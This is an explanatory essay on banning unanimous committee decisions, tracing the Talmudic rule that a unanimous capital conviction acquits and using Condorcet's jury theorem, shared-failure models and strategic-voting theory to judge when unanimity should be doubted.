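# Banning Unanimous Committee Decisions: Theory and Evidence on Dissent and Decision Quality

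## What a ban on unanimity is and how to judge whether it works

A unanimity ban is a rule that a proposal fails, or goes back for further review, if every member votes for it. Most committees instead treat a vote of nine to none as a stronger mandate than five to four, and some have a unanimity requirement, under which a proposal passes only if every member votes for it. People who favour a ban think complete agreement can be a sign that something is wrong, such as members deferring to a strong chair or all relying on the same bad source.

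The best-known ban is well over a thousand years old and comes from the Babylonian Talmud, a compilation of Jewish law and rabbinic argument about it. In the tractate on courts (Sanhedrin 17a), the sage Rav Kahana teaches that when all the judges in a capital case favor conviction, they acquit the defendant.

### The court that could not convict unanimously

An ordinary capital court had 23 judges. According to the Mishnah, the older code on which the Talmud comments, a majority of one was enough to acquit, but a conviction needed a majority of two (*Tractate Sanhedrin*, translated by Herbert Danby, 1919). The rabbis based this rule on a verse in Exodus against following a multitude to convict. If the vote was twelve to eleven for conviction, the court added two more judges. Because 23 votes cannot split by exactly two, a full bench needed thirteen votes against ten to convict, according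 to the commentary on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts.

With Rav Kahana's rule added to this procedure, the defendant goes free if eleven or fewer judges vote to convict. Twelve votes to convict bring in new judges, thirteen to twenty-two lead to a conviction, and all twenty-three set the defendant free again. The combined rule is non-monotone, meaning that an extra vote for a proposal can lower its chance of passing. It is also one-sided, since a unanimous vote to acquit stood.

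The Talmud's reason is procedural. A capital court could acquit on the day of the hearing but could not convict until the next day. According to the Mishnah, the judges spent the interval in pairs, eating little, drinking no wine and discussing the case through the night, and in the morning a judge who had argued for conviction could argue for acquittal, but not the reverse. The delay was meant to give someone time to think of a defence. According to Sefaria's explanatory translation, if all the judges already favour conviction, nobody is left to argue for acquittal and the night cannot serve its purpose. The objection is that a required stage of the trial has not happened, which does not imply that the evidence was weak.

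The ban could apply to the judges' opening opinions or to their final verdict. Rav Kahana's wording, that all the judges "saw" guilt, fits a final verdict. Maimonides, who codified the law in the twelfth century, wrote instead of judges who all declare the defendant guilty at the start of the case, and added that some must argue for the defendant before a majority can convict. Feldman, in *The Many Lessons of Justice Scalia's Favorite Gemara*, describes why some later scholars emphasized that change. They objected that judges might argue hard for days and then agree, and that such a verdict ought to be the most reliable of all. On their reading of Maimonides, the rule applies only to judges who had made up their minds before the discussion began. A committee that copied this version would poll its members before they talk and would let a unanimous final vote stand.

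*The Unanimous Verdict According to the Talmud* (Glatt, 2013) collects commentators' defenses of the rule, which rest on different grounds. In the nineteenth century, Zvi Hirsch Chajes pointed to the next lines of the Talmud, which require a candidate for the bench to be able to argue that a plainly impure carcass is pure. He reasoned that judges with that skill who cannot find one argument for a defendant are failing at their job, and he suspected collusion. Three centuries earlier, Judah Loew of Prague held that the court exists to look for innocence, so a bench that has not looked is not acting as a court. He accepted that guilty people would sometimes go free as a result.

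Two Hasidic explanations start from the idea that punishment cleanses the wrongdoer. Menachem Mendel Schneerson thought that a person condemned by every judge was too wicked to deserve cleansing by a human court, while Menachem Mendel Morgenstern thought such a person would be so shaken by the vote that he would repent without punishment. Because neither explanation concerns faulty judging, neither gives a modern committee a reason to doubt its own agreement. Meir Halevi Abulafia, a medieval authority, reportedly read the passage as saying that the court sends a unanimously convicted defendant straight to execution, without the overnight wait, because the Aramaic verb for "acquit" can also mean "send away". Feldman notes that the surviving editions of Abulafia's commentary do not clearly contain this view. Scholars have also disagreed about whether the rule governs the ordinary bench of 23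 or only the Great Sanhedrin of 71.

The sharpest critic was Baruch Epstein. Feldman reports his objection that if the bench really has failed, the court could add judges or send the case to another court. Epstein thought that releasing a murderer because his guilt looks beyond dispute rewarded the crime. (Sefaria's *Unanimous Juries in Louisiana* reproduces a passage in which his father, Yechiel Michel Epstein, defended the rule on the ground that facts emerge most clearly through argument.) The son's objection applies to committees in general, because agreement may be good evidence that something went wrong in the deliberation but still be a poor reason to reject the proposal.

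None of this shows whether the rule produced better verdicts. Jewish authorities lost the right to inflict capital punishment under Roman rule, as the Posen Library's *Mishnah Sanhedrin* explains, and the destruction of the Temple in 70 CE made the loss more lasting. Rav Kahana taught long afterwards. An essay in Walter Jacob and Moshe Zemer's edited collection *Crime and Punishment in Jewish Law* finds little evidence that a working court ever applied the Talmud's strict capital procedures, and treats them as largely theoretical. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits*, which formally models the Sanhedrin as a defence against judges under outside control, traces Rav Kahana's rule into Maimonides' code but no further, because the later standard code left out capital procedure. The rule survives as doctrine, with no body of cases to test it against, so its age and prestige should carry no weight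 with a committee considering it.

### Four rules that people confuse

Talk of "banning unanimity" can refer to at least four arrangements, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

Under automatic rejection, the Talmudic version, a unanimous vote defeats the proposal. In the Sanhedrin this defeat was permanent. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia, the court could never reopen an acquittal, even if the clearest proof of guilt turned up later. A single vote against would have saved the proposal, so a member who supports it has a motive to cast a token dissent, a vote against made only to satisfy the rule.

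Return for review is milder. The usual example is a Peter Drucker story, repeated in Fortune (2015), about Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors. Sloan asked a senior committee whether everyone agreed with the decision before them, and everyone nodded. He then proposed postponing further discussion until the next meeting "to give ourselves time to develop disagreement". The story is an anecdote about one chairman's judgement and includes no record of how the postponed decision turned out. It also doesn't cover what happens if the committee agrees again, which a written rule would have to settle. If the second unanimous vote carries, the rule adds a delay and some extra work. If it doesn't, the rule amounts to automatic rejection with an extra meeting.

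A rule can instead require the committee to appoint a critic, such as a devil's advocate, who speaks before the vote. The vote then counts as usual, so a unanimous decision still passes. Nobody needs to cast a token dissent, but the critic may have to argue a case they don't believe.

Finally, a committee may have a duty to record reasons for and against its decision. Dewan points to the Mishnah, which provides for two scribes to write down the words of the judges who would acquit and of those who would convict. A modern committee could vote unanimously and still satisfy such a duty by writing out the best case against its own decision. Dewan thinks the ban needs recorded reasons, because a silent vote against is easy to arrange and a reasoned opinion that others will examine is much harder to fake. That is an argument for having both rules, but they are separate, and a committee could keep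 the records without adopting the ban.

Only automatic rejection and return for review change the effect of a unanimous vote, and only they count as unanimity bans here.

### Scoring what a group decides

When a decision has a correct answer, the simplest measure of a group is accuracy, the share of its decisions that are correct. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but committees usually care whether a mistake is a false approval, which passes a proposal that should have failed, or a false rejection, which fails one that should have passed. A ban with automatic rejection will tend to reduce false approvals and increase false rejections. An invented example shows how much these measures can differ.

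Suppose a committee hears 100 proposals, of which 80 are sound. Under majority rule it approves 76 of the sound ones and 8 of the unsound ones. Its accuracy is 88 per cent (76 correct approvals and 12 correct rejections). The committee then adopts a ban on unanimity. Members vote exactly as before, but the 22 proposals they approve unanimously, 16 sound and 6 unsound, now fail.

| | Majority rule | Majority rule with a ban |
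|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals approved | 76 | 60 |
| False approvals | 8 | 2 |
| False rejections | 4 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 78% |

Accuracy has dropped by ten points while false approvals have fallen by three quarters. The ban removes 6 false approvals and adds 16 false rejections, so whether the committee is better off depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a false approval does *c* times the harm of a false rejection, the ban reduces total harm when 6*c* is greater than 16, or when a false approval is at least about 2.7 times as bad. A false approval may easily be that bad when a panel licenses a drug with lethal side effects, but it probably isn't when a panel awards small research grants.

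The same weighing applies to a single vote. A person who thinks a false approval is *c* times as harmful as a false rejection should approve only when the probability that the proposal is right is at least *c*/(1 + *c*). This minimum is the person's threshold of doubt, which is 50 per cent when *c* = 1 and 80 per cent when *c* = 4.

Studies of dissent often report process measures, such as how many facts the group discussed, how long it talked and how many options it considered, instead of the accuracy of its decision. Process measures are easier to collect, but they can improve when accuracy does not. In *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave three-person groups a series of four hidden profiles, tasks in which the best option can be found only by pooling facts that different members hold separately. Some groups talked freely.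 In the others, each member had to argue for one of the three options regardless of their own view, and the roles rotated during the discussion. The groups with assigned roles brought up more facts, and with practice they brought up more of the facts that only one member had known, but their decisions did not get significantly better with practice.

Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm* reports two experiments that suggest why more discussion may not be enough. Participants worked alone. In the first experiment, they received their own share of the facts about some job candidates and then read the record of a discussion in which every fact came out. They still hardly ever solved the hidden profiles. A rule that brings out more facts has therefore improved the process, but its effect on accuracy still needs to be measured.

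### Condorcet's theorem and the votes it assumes

The usual argument for trusting agreement rests on the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The theorem concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that each member is more likely to be right than wrong, all with the same probability, and that their votes are independent, meaning that learning whether one member is right gives no information about whether another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct rises as (odd-numbered) groups get larger, and approaches certainty.

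If three members are each right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, slightly more often than any member alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems* extends the calculation to larger groups, and the figure passes 80 per cent at 17 members.

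All of this assumes that the members judge independently. If all three adopt the conclusion of the same consultant's report, and such reports are right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is also right 60 per cent of the time, because the three votes reflect one opinion. The vote will always be unanimous, including in the 40 per cent of cases where it is wrong.

Secret ballots do not solve this problem. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), warn that votes are not necessarily independent just because members do not influence each other. Members who never confer may still share the same evidence, training or stuffy room, and any of these can push them towards the same error. Sometimes the evidence is misleading, so that each member is more likely to be wrong than right. A majority can then be less likely to be right than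 a single member. Three independent members who are each right 40 per cent of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2 per cent of the time.

Jewish law had its own protections for judges' independence. A judge could not simply adopt the reasoning of a respected colleague, as *Issuing a Capital Verdict by a One-Vote Majority* explains, and in capital cases the junior judges spoke first so that senior judges would not sway them. These are sensible precautions against copying, but they don't help when all 23 judges have heard the same convincing liar.

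### The question to put to a ban

The question "does banning unanimity work?" is too vague to answer, first because it lacks a comparison. If members keep voting as they did, adding a ban to majority rule changes only the outcomes of unanimous votes. A committee that requires unanimity cannot also reject unanimous decisions automatically, because no proposal could ever pass. It would have to switch to majority rule, so the comparison is between majority rule with a ban and majority rule without one. Automatic rejection should also be compared with returning unanimous decisions for review. If review would catch most of the bad proposals, automatic rejection would block good ones while stopping few additional bad ones.

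A decision can be judged by its accuracy only when it has a correct answer. A court's verdict has one, because the defendant either committed the act or did not. A safety panel's decision usually has one too, though the panel may not learn it for years. There may be no correct answer when a committee divides a budget between two worthy causes. A ban then needs another justification, such as fairness or public confidence, which the measures above do not cover.

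Finally, judging a ban requires deciding which error is worse, and the Sanhedrin's lawyers were clear about this. Maimonides, in Sefaria's text of *Sefer HaMitzvot*, Negative Commandments 290, considers a man found holding a dripping knife over a dying enemy whom he had chased into a house. No witness saw the blow, so the court may not execute him. Maimonides argues that the worst result of this strictness is that a sinner goes free, whereas courts that convict on strong appearances will sometimes kill the innocent. A ban that acquits a defendant whom every judge votes to convict fits that ranking. If the same ban applied to a committee deciding whether to evacuate a town below a failing dam, a unanimous vote to evacuate would leave the residents in danger.

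For a given type of decision, the ban works if adding it to the committee's present rule reduces the total harm from false approvals, false rejections and any delay. If votes stay the same, automatic rejection meets that test only when the number of wrong unanimous approvals, multiplied by *c*, exceeds the number of right ones. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that measures this for a real ban, but researchers have measured dissent extensively.

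## Deciding whether a unanimous vote should be doubted

How much to doubt a unanimous vote can be calculated, mainly from how often each member is right and how often a failure sways the whole committee at once. Even if such failures are rare, a 4–1 vote can be better evidence for a proposal than a 5–0 vote. But a 5–0 vote is usually still good evidence, and a committee that rejects unanimous votes will often make more mistakes than if it accepted them.

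### How far a vote should shift belief

Suppose *n* members vote on a proposal that is either sound or unsound. As in Condorcet's theorem, they judge independently and each is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half. Here *p* is also the same for sound and unsound proposals. If the proposal is sound, the probability that a particular group of *k* members votes yes while the rest vote no is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If the proposal is unsound, the yes voters are the ones making a mistake, and the probability is (1 − p)ᵏpⁿ⁻ᵏ. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the vote is when the proposal is sound:

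(p / (1 − p))²ᵏ⁻ⁿ

Multiplying the odds before the vote by this ratio gives the odds after it. For five members who are each right 70 per cent of the time, p/(1 − p) is about 2.33. A 4–1 vote has an exponent of 3, so the ratio is 2.33 cubed, or 12.7. If sound and unsound proposals are equally common, the vote raises the odds from even to 12.7 to 1, which is a 93 per cent chance that the proposal is sound. A 5–0 vote has a ratio of about 69, which makes the chance 99 per cent.

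The exponent is the margin of the vote, so in this model the size of the committee makes no difference once the margin is known. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives an example with fourteen advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. Their majority is right 93.8 per cent of the time overall, but only 84.5 per cent of the time when they split 8–6. Two advisers who agree are also right 84.5 per cent of the time, because the margin is again two. A larger margin always justifies more confidence in this model, so the model gives no reason to ban unanimous votes.

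### Adding a shared failure

Now suppose that with probability λ a shared failure makes every member vote yes regardless of the truth, perhaps because nobody dares to contradict the chair. People outside the meeting see the votes but not the failure. Dewan had deliberate capture of a court in mind, but the arithmetic is the same for an unintentional failure.

A split vote can only come from a healthy meeting, because a failed one always ends in unanimity. The failure therefore makes every split vote rarer by the same factor, 1 − λ, for sound and unsound proposals alike. The factor cancels, and the ratio for 4–1 stays at 12.7. A unanimous yes can come from a healthy meeting or a failed one, so its ratio becomes:

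[(1 − λ)pⁿ + λ] / [(1 − λ)(1 − p)ⁿ + λ]

With λ at 5 per cent, the top line is 0.210 and the bottom line is 0.052, so the ratio is about 4.0. The table starts from even odds.

| Vote | Chance the proposal is sound, no shared failure | Chance the proposal is sound, 5% shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 70% | 70% |
| 4–1 | 93% | 93% |
| 5–0 | 99% | 80% |

Five independent members would all approve an unsound proposal only about once in 400 tries, so if even one meeting in twenty fails, failed meetings would account for most unanimous approvals of unsound proposals. Out of 1,000 proposals, the committee would approve about 131 unanimously, 50 of them in failed meetings.

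Dewan's Proposition 1 gives the general result. As the failure rate λ rises, the ratio for a unanimous vote falls steadily towards 1, while the ratio for a vote with one dissenter stays the same. For any committee of three or more, the two ratios are equal at exactly one failure rate, which is about 1.2 per cent in the five-member example. Above about 11 per cent, a 5–0 vote is weaker evidence than even a 3–2 vote.

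The crossing point falls very quickly as committees grow. With the same 70 per cent accuracy, it is about one in 11,000 for nine members and about four in a trillion for a bench of 23. These figures mostly reflect the model's assumption that votes are independent. It treats 22 agreeing judges as 22 separate pieces of evidence, which no real bench provides.

### Weaker evidence is still evidence

The ratio for a unanimous vote stays above 1 however common the failure is, because healthy members are always more likely to agree on a sound proposal than on an unsound one. In the example, a 5–0 vote raises the chance that the proposal is sound from 50 to 80 per cent. An observer should therefore be less confident than after a 4–1 vote but more confident than before the vote, whereas automatic rejection treats a unanimous vote as evidence against the proposal.

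Of the 131 unanimous approvals, about 105 are of sound proposals and 26 are of unsound ones. If members keep voting as they did, a ban with automatic rejection prevents 26 false approvals but causes 105 false rejections, and accuracy falls from 82.0 to 74.1 per cent.

The ban makes sense only if false approvals are much worse than false rejections. A person whose threshold of doubt is below 80 per cent should approve after either a 4–1 or a 5–0 vote. A person whose threshold is between 80 and 93 per cent should approve only after a 4–1 vote. Thresholds in this range mean that a false approval is between 4 and 12.7 times as harmful as a false rejection. Above 93 per cent, no vote by these five members is convincing enough, and the committee should reject everything or look for better evidence.

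Dewan's Proposition 2 covers that middle range. When the threshold lies between the two ratios, the best rule is to approve a proposal that receives from some minimum number of votes up to *n* − 1, and to reject one that receives *n*. On a five-member committee, a proposal is 80 per cent likely to be sound after a 5–0 vote but only 70 per cent likely after a 3–2 vote. Anyone who rejects the first as too weak should therefore reject the second as well, and approve only after a 4–1 vote. A committee that added a ban on unanimity to simple majority rule would reject proposals passed 5–0 while still approving the weaker ones passed 3–2.

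The starting odds matter too. If four proposals in five are sound, a 5–0 vote leaves a 94 per cent chance that the proposal is sound, and a ban is harder to defend. If only one in five is sound, 5–0 brings the chance to just 50 per cent. A committee that sees even fewer sound proposals than that would become more accurate by rejecting unanimous votes, even if it regarded both errors as equally bad. (It should reject 3–2 votes as well.)

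Unanimity counts against a proposal only if the failure behind it is more common when the proposal is unsound. For example, a company might pressure safety reviewers only when its product is dangerous. If pressure never affected votes on sound proposals, it would have to determine about 17 per cent of the votes on unsound ones before a 5–0 result should make anyone less confident in a proposal than they were before the vote. A committee that suspects this kind of pressure has a better case for automatic rejection than one that worries about general conformity.

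### Sending the decision back

Return for review can avoid most of the false rejections, but its benefit depends on whether reviewers can detect the failure. Suppose they recognise all 50 failed meetings and pass those proposals to five new members who judge independently. The failed meetings got 25 of the 50 right, by luck. The new members would get about 42 right, raising the committee's overall accuracy from 82.0 to 83.7 per cent. If the reviewers recognised only half of the failed meetings, the gain would be half as large. If they recognised all 50 but also threw out 17 of the 80 sound proposals that healthy meetings had approved unanimously, the gain would disappear.

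If the same five members meet again under the same chair with the same briefing, they will probably vote 5–0 again, and the review will catch few of the failures.

New members can help even when nobody knows which meetings failed. A panel of five independent newcomers is right 83.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a unanimous approval in this example. Giving all 131 proposals to new panels would therefore raise overall accuracy, but only by about half a percentage point, which may not justify the extra work.

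### Witnesses in a line-up and judges on a bench

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, applied the same reasoning to police line-ups. They took their error rates from an experiment with simulated crimes, in which 48 per cent of witnesses failed to identify the culprit when the culprit was in the line-up, and 80 per cent picked somebody when the culprit was absent. Gunn and colleagues divided the 80 per cent by the six people in the line-up to get a 13.3 per cent chance that a witness picks an innocent suspect.

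They then assumed that a few line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out or an officer steers the witnesses. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. Before any witness has spoken, the chance of guilt is 50 per cent.

If 1 per cent of line-ups are biased, the calculated chance that the suspect is guilty peaks after three matching witnesses, never reaches 95 per cent, and falls to about 52 per cent after thirteen. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the chance peaks after five matching witnesses. It is then only slightly lower after ten witnesses (about 97.7 per cent) than after three (about 98.3 per cent), so a court that would convict on three should usually convict on ten.

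A reply on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, also titled *Too good to be true*, objected that the paper contained no data on police line-ups and probably relied heavily on assuming independence. The objection about data is fair for the two numbers that drive the result, the bias rate and the 90 per cent, because Gunn and colleagues assumed both. The blog was also responding to a news report that many agreeing witnesses become "no better than a random guess". In the model, confidence falls back towards the chance of guilt before the line-up, which was 50 per cent in this case. If other evidence had already made guilt 90 per cent likely, confidence would fall back towards 90 per cent.

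Gunn and colleagues made a similar calculation for the Sanhedrin. They assume that half of the defendants are guilty and that each of the 23 judges votes to convict an innocent defendant 14 per cent of the time and to acquit a guilty one 25 per cent of the time. These error rates come from Spencer's *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (2006) and describe the verdicts of whole juries, so applying them to individual judges is questionable. In a biased trial, each judge has a 95 per cent chance of voting to convict, a figure they admit is arbitrary. If 1 per cent of trials are biased, these inputs give the following results.

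| Votes to convict, out of 23 | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|
| 20 | 99% |
| 21 | 95% |
| 22 | 79% |
| 23 | 59% |

In Dewan's model a failure always produces a vote of 23–0, so 22–1 is the most convincing result possible. In Gunn and colleagues' model, a biased trial is more likely to leave one dissenter than none, so a single dissent is much less reassuring and confidence starts to fall before the bench is unanimous. To be 90 per cent sure, a court would have to reject votes of 22–1 as well, which Rav Kahana's rule accepts. Gunn and colleagues recommend an upper limit on agreement as well as a lower one, but nothing in their model supports setting the upper limit exactly one vote short of unanimity. They also warn that the exact numbers are unlikely to be right, partly because judges talk to each other.

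Dellsén, in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, similarly argues that complete agreement among scientists can support a theory less than agreement with some dissent. In an invented example, at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory. There is a 1 per cent chance that the others simply follow the majority. Otherwise, each of them judges independently and is right 90 per cent of the time. Support for the theory is strongest when 95 experts accept it. Complete agreement still clearly supports it, but only about as much as acceptance by 86 would. Dellsén excludes questions on which experts can hardly be wrong, such as whether the Earth is roughly spherical, because the absence of dissent there is no reason for doubt.

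### When the ranking does not reverse

These results assume that the vote in a failed meeting is unrelated to the truth. Members who all copy a respected colleague also vote as a block, but that colleague is probably right more often than not. Dewan accepts that such copying, where early opinions set the direction, would not produce as clean a reversal. Suppose that in a failed meeting all five members adopt the view of someone who is right 70 per cent of the time. The failure rate at which a 4–1 vote becomes more reliable than a 5–0 vote then rises from 1.2 to 4.2 per cent. If that person is right more than 93 per cent of the time, a 4–1 vote is never more reliable.

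Members may also copy only some of the time. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) uses a standard model in which each member separately copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability and otherwise decides alone. If four members each copy the fifth 30 per cent of the time, and everyone's own judgement is right 70 per cent of the time, a proposal has a 93 per cent chance of being sound after a 5–0 vote in favour, compared with 79 per cent after a 4–1 vote. Unanimity is therefore still the stronger evidence here, even though the members are far from independent.

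Misleading evidence does not make a unanimous vote less reliable than a split one either, provided members still make their mistakes separately. Suppose the evidence is deceptive in one case out of ten, so that each member is right only 30 per cent of the time, and in the other cases each is right 70 per cent of the time. A 5–0 vote then gives an 89 per cent chance that the proposal is sound, compared with 84 per cent for 4–1. Confidence can never exceed 90 per cent, however many members agree, because one case in ten is deceptive, and a ban on unanimity would not change that limit. This fits a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, in which even a huge group is only as reliable as the evidence its members share.

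A failed meeting may also end with a dissenting vote. Dewan's Proposition 8 shows that the best rule stays the same if this happens rarely enough. In the five-member example with a 5 per cent failure rate, 5–0 is again stronger evidence than 4–1 once slightly more than half of the failed meetings end 4–1.

When a decision is easy, independent members will often all agree. If five of them are each right 90 per cent of the time, all five will be right 59 per cent of the time, so most of their unanimous votes are honest. With a 5 per cent failure rate and both answers equally likely beforehand, automatically rejecting unanimous votes would cut this committee's accuracy from 97 to 69 per cent.

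Most committees hear both easy and hard cases, and a lone dissent suggests that the case is hard. Ignoring differences in difficulty therefore makes unanimity look more suspicious than it is. Suppose members are right 90 per cent of the time on half of the cases and 60 per cent on the rest. The failure rate must then exceed 4.3 per cent before a 4–1 decision is more likely to be right than a 5–0 decision. If members were right 75 per cent of the time on every case, the same average, the threshold would be 0.8 per cent.

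Discussion makes the largest difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, members who share their information judge from the same sources, so their opinions may converge. If our five members, each right 70 per cent of the time at first, compare their initial opinions and all adopt the majority view, they will vote unanimously every time and be right 83.7 per cent of the time. A ban on unanimous final votes would block every proposal they wanted to pass.

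Dewan argues that the first two propositions hold whether the court counts opening opinions or final votes. The argument works for failed meetings, which are unanimous at both stages. But the formula also assumes that healthy members vote independently, which is much more plausible before they have talked. A committee that wants to use unanimity as a warning sign should take a private poll before discussion.

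### Estimating the failure rate

To apply any of this, a committee needs an estimate of λ. The most direct method is to slip in test proposals known to be unsound and count how many pass unanimously. Five healthy members with 70 per cent accuracy would unanimously approve about one in 400, so 200 tests would probably produce none or one. With a 5 per cent failure rate, they would produce about ten. Lower rates are harder to detect. With a 1 per cent failure rate, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance that none of the 200 tests passed unanimously, and few committees could run that many.

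Large tests are easier to run on AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models to judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of these (9.1 per cent), whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. If shared failures caused all 29 errors, they affected about 3 per cent of the 1,000 pairs, or more if some failures happened to produce the right answer.

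The same data give little support to automatically rejecting unanimous votes. The panel's majority was right on 90.9 per cent of the unanimous pairs but on only 63.1 per cent of the pairs where any model disagreed. Unanimous answers can therefore be much more reliable than the average split one, even with a very large excess of shared errors. Kohli pooled all the split votes, so the comparison doesn't show whether 8–1 was more reliable than 9–0.

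Counting unanimous votes is not enough to estimate the failure rate, λ. In the five-member example, a failure rate of 5 per cent raises the share of proposals that pass unanimously from 8.5 to 13.1 per cent, but a run of easy proposals could produce the same increase.

Spencer estimates the average accuracy of jury verdicts, without knowing which are correct, by comparing them with another rating of the same cases, such as the judge's. This comparison can miss the errors that make a unanimous vote wrong, because a judge and jury who believed the same lying witness will agree with each other. To detect an error its members share, a committee needs a second rater who could not have been exposed to the cause of that error, such as an outsider who works from the original evidence and does not know how the members voted.

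## Predicting how members will vote under a ban

A ban would probably change how members vote, although the calculations so far assumed it wouldn't. A member who supports a proposal may cast a token dissent to save it. This is a form of what economists call strategic voting, which means voting to influence the outcome instead of reporting what one's own evidence suggests. The effect of token dissent depends mostly on whether members see each other's votes, whether they can talk beforehand and whether they want the same thing as the body they serve.

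### When a vote changes the result

A member's vote matters only when the other votes leave the result open, and game theorists call such a voter pivotal. A strategic member therefore asks which votes by the others would make him or her pivotal, and what those votes would imply about the proposal.

Under a unanimity requirement, this reasoning can lead members to vote against their own evidence. Take the committee of five from the previous section, whose members are each right 70 per cent of the time. A member whose evidence points against the proposal can block it, but a no vote changes the outcome only if the other four have all voted yes. If those four voted honestly, four pieces of evidence favour the proposal and one opposes it, so the proposal is 93 per cent likely to be sound. A member with a threshold of doubt below 93 per cent should then vote yes.

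Feddersen and Pesendorfer built a model of juries on this reasoning in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen describes such a juror as one person with limited information delegating the decision to the group.

If everyone reasoned this way all the time, yes votes would carry no information and the reasoning would no longer hold. In the stable outcome, or equilibrium, members with contrary evidence vote yes only some of the time, just often enough that a pivotal member cannot do better by switching. If the five members have a threshold of 50 per cent and all behave alike, those with contrary evidence vote yes about 58 per cent of the time.

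| | Majority rule, honest votes | Unanimity requirement, honest votes | Unanimity requirement, strategic votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound proposals approved | 16.3% | 0.2% | 17.8% |
| Sound proposals rejected | 16.3% | 83.2% | 48.8% |

The unanimity requirement almost eliminates false approvals when members vote honestly, but when they vote strategically it produces more false approvals and more false rejections than majority rule does with honest votes. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. The same pattern appears in the example, where a committee of twelve approves 20.7 per cent of unsound proposals. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* reports that some people do vote strategically in the laboratory.

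The result depends on what the model leaves out. In *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, Coughlan (1997) separately added two features of real trials, mistrials and limited communication before the vote. If a jury must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, a single guilty vote against eleven to acquit causes a mistrial, so a juror who thinks the defendant innocent has something to lose by voting guilty. With either addition, Coughlan found general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium, and when jurors vote honestly in these models, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. Dewan notes that the version with communication requires the jurors' thresholds to be sufficiently alike.

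The kind of evidence matters too. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, jurors receive a simple signal of guilt or innocence. Duggan and Martinelli (1998) let jurors receive evidence of any strength, and found that unanimity then favours convicting the innocent only under a certain condition. The case against unanimity requirements is therefore weaker than the table suggests, particularly for committees that talk.

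### The vote cast to avoid unanimity

Adding a ban to majority rule gives each member two ways to be pivotal. In a committee of five, a yes vote carries the proposal if exactly two others vote yes, and defeats it if all four others vote yes.

Suppose the ballot is secret and simultaneous, both kinds of error are equally bad, and the other four members vote honestly. A member with favourable evidence has to weigh two cases. If the others split 2–2, a yes vote approves a proposal that is 70 per cent likely to be sound. If the others all vote yes, a yes vote defeats a proposal that is 99 per cent likely to be sound. For a sound proposal, the two cases are about equally common (26 and 24 per cent of the time), but voting the wrong way is much more serious in the second, so the member does better by voting no.

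So honest voting is not stable in this committee, even though its members differ only in their evidence. One stable alternative is for a particular member to vote no whatever their evidence. This token dissent prevents unanimity but discards one member's judgement. The committee would be right 78.4 per cent of the time, compared with 83.7 per cent under majority rule and 75.4 per cent if everyone voted honestly under the ban. The members would have to agree on who dissents, because if three of them independently decide to, a proposal that all five support fails by two votes to three.

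The temptation to vote dishonestly depends on how likely unanimity is. If members are right 70 per cent of the time, honest voting is no longer each member's best choice in committees of three, five and seven. With nine or more members, unanimity is rare enough that honest voting is again the best choice.

*A Talmudic constrained voting majority rule* (Bar-El and Schwarz, 2021) models the Sanhedrin as a bench that convicts on 13 votes out of 23 and declares a mistrial if all 23 vote to convict. The paper derives the conditions for honest and for strategic voting. In the model, the bench convicts fewer innocent defendants than Feddersen and Pesendorfer or Coughlan calculated for their juries, but acquits marginally more guilty ones.

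The ban may contribute little to that. If 23 independent judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and vote honestly, they convict 0.7 per cent of innocent defendants and fail to convict 5.5 per cent of guilty ones. These error rates depend almost entirely on the requirement of 13 votes to convict. Only about one guilty defendant in 3,650 escapes because the vote is unanimous. The ban matters more when the case is clear. If each judge is right 90 per cent of the time, an honest bench would vote unanimously against about 9 per cent of guilty defendants, and a judge who wanted them convicted would have a good reason to cast a token dissent.

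Open voting makes this much easier to arrange. Dewan considers judges who vote one after another, starting with the most junior, and hear the votes already cast. If 22 judges have voted to convict, the last one can choose the verdict. A judge who wants a conviction votes to acquit, which leaves the count at 22–1, and a judge who wants an acquittal votes to convict, which makes the vote unanimous and triggers the ban. Dewan's Proposition 3 shows that the last judge does this in every equilibrium. It follows, by Proposition 4, that the ban never overturns a conviction that the judges would have wanted without it. In our committee of five, a last voter who has seen the other votes can restore accuracy to 83.7 per cent, the same as under majority rule without a ban.

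The argument requires judges willing to vote against their own opinion. Feldman recounts that Ohr HaChaim, a classical commentator on the Bible, considered this case and ruled that a judge who believes the defendant guilty must not vote "innocent" to secure the conviction, and that a lone judge who believes him innocent must not vote "guilty" to complete the unanimity and free him. Jonathan Eybeschütz was among those who disagreed. Under a ban, a committee will lose the sound proposals that everyone supports if its members share Ohr HaChaim's view, but not if they vote tactically.

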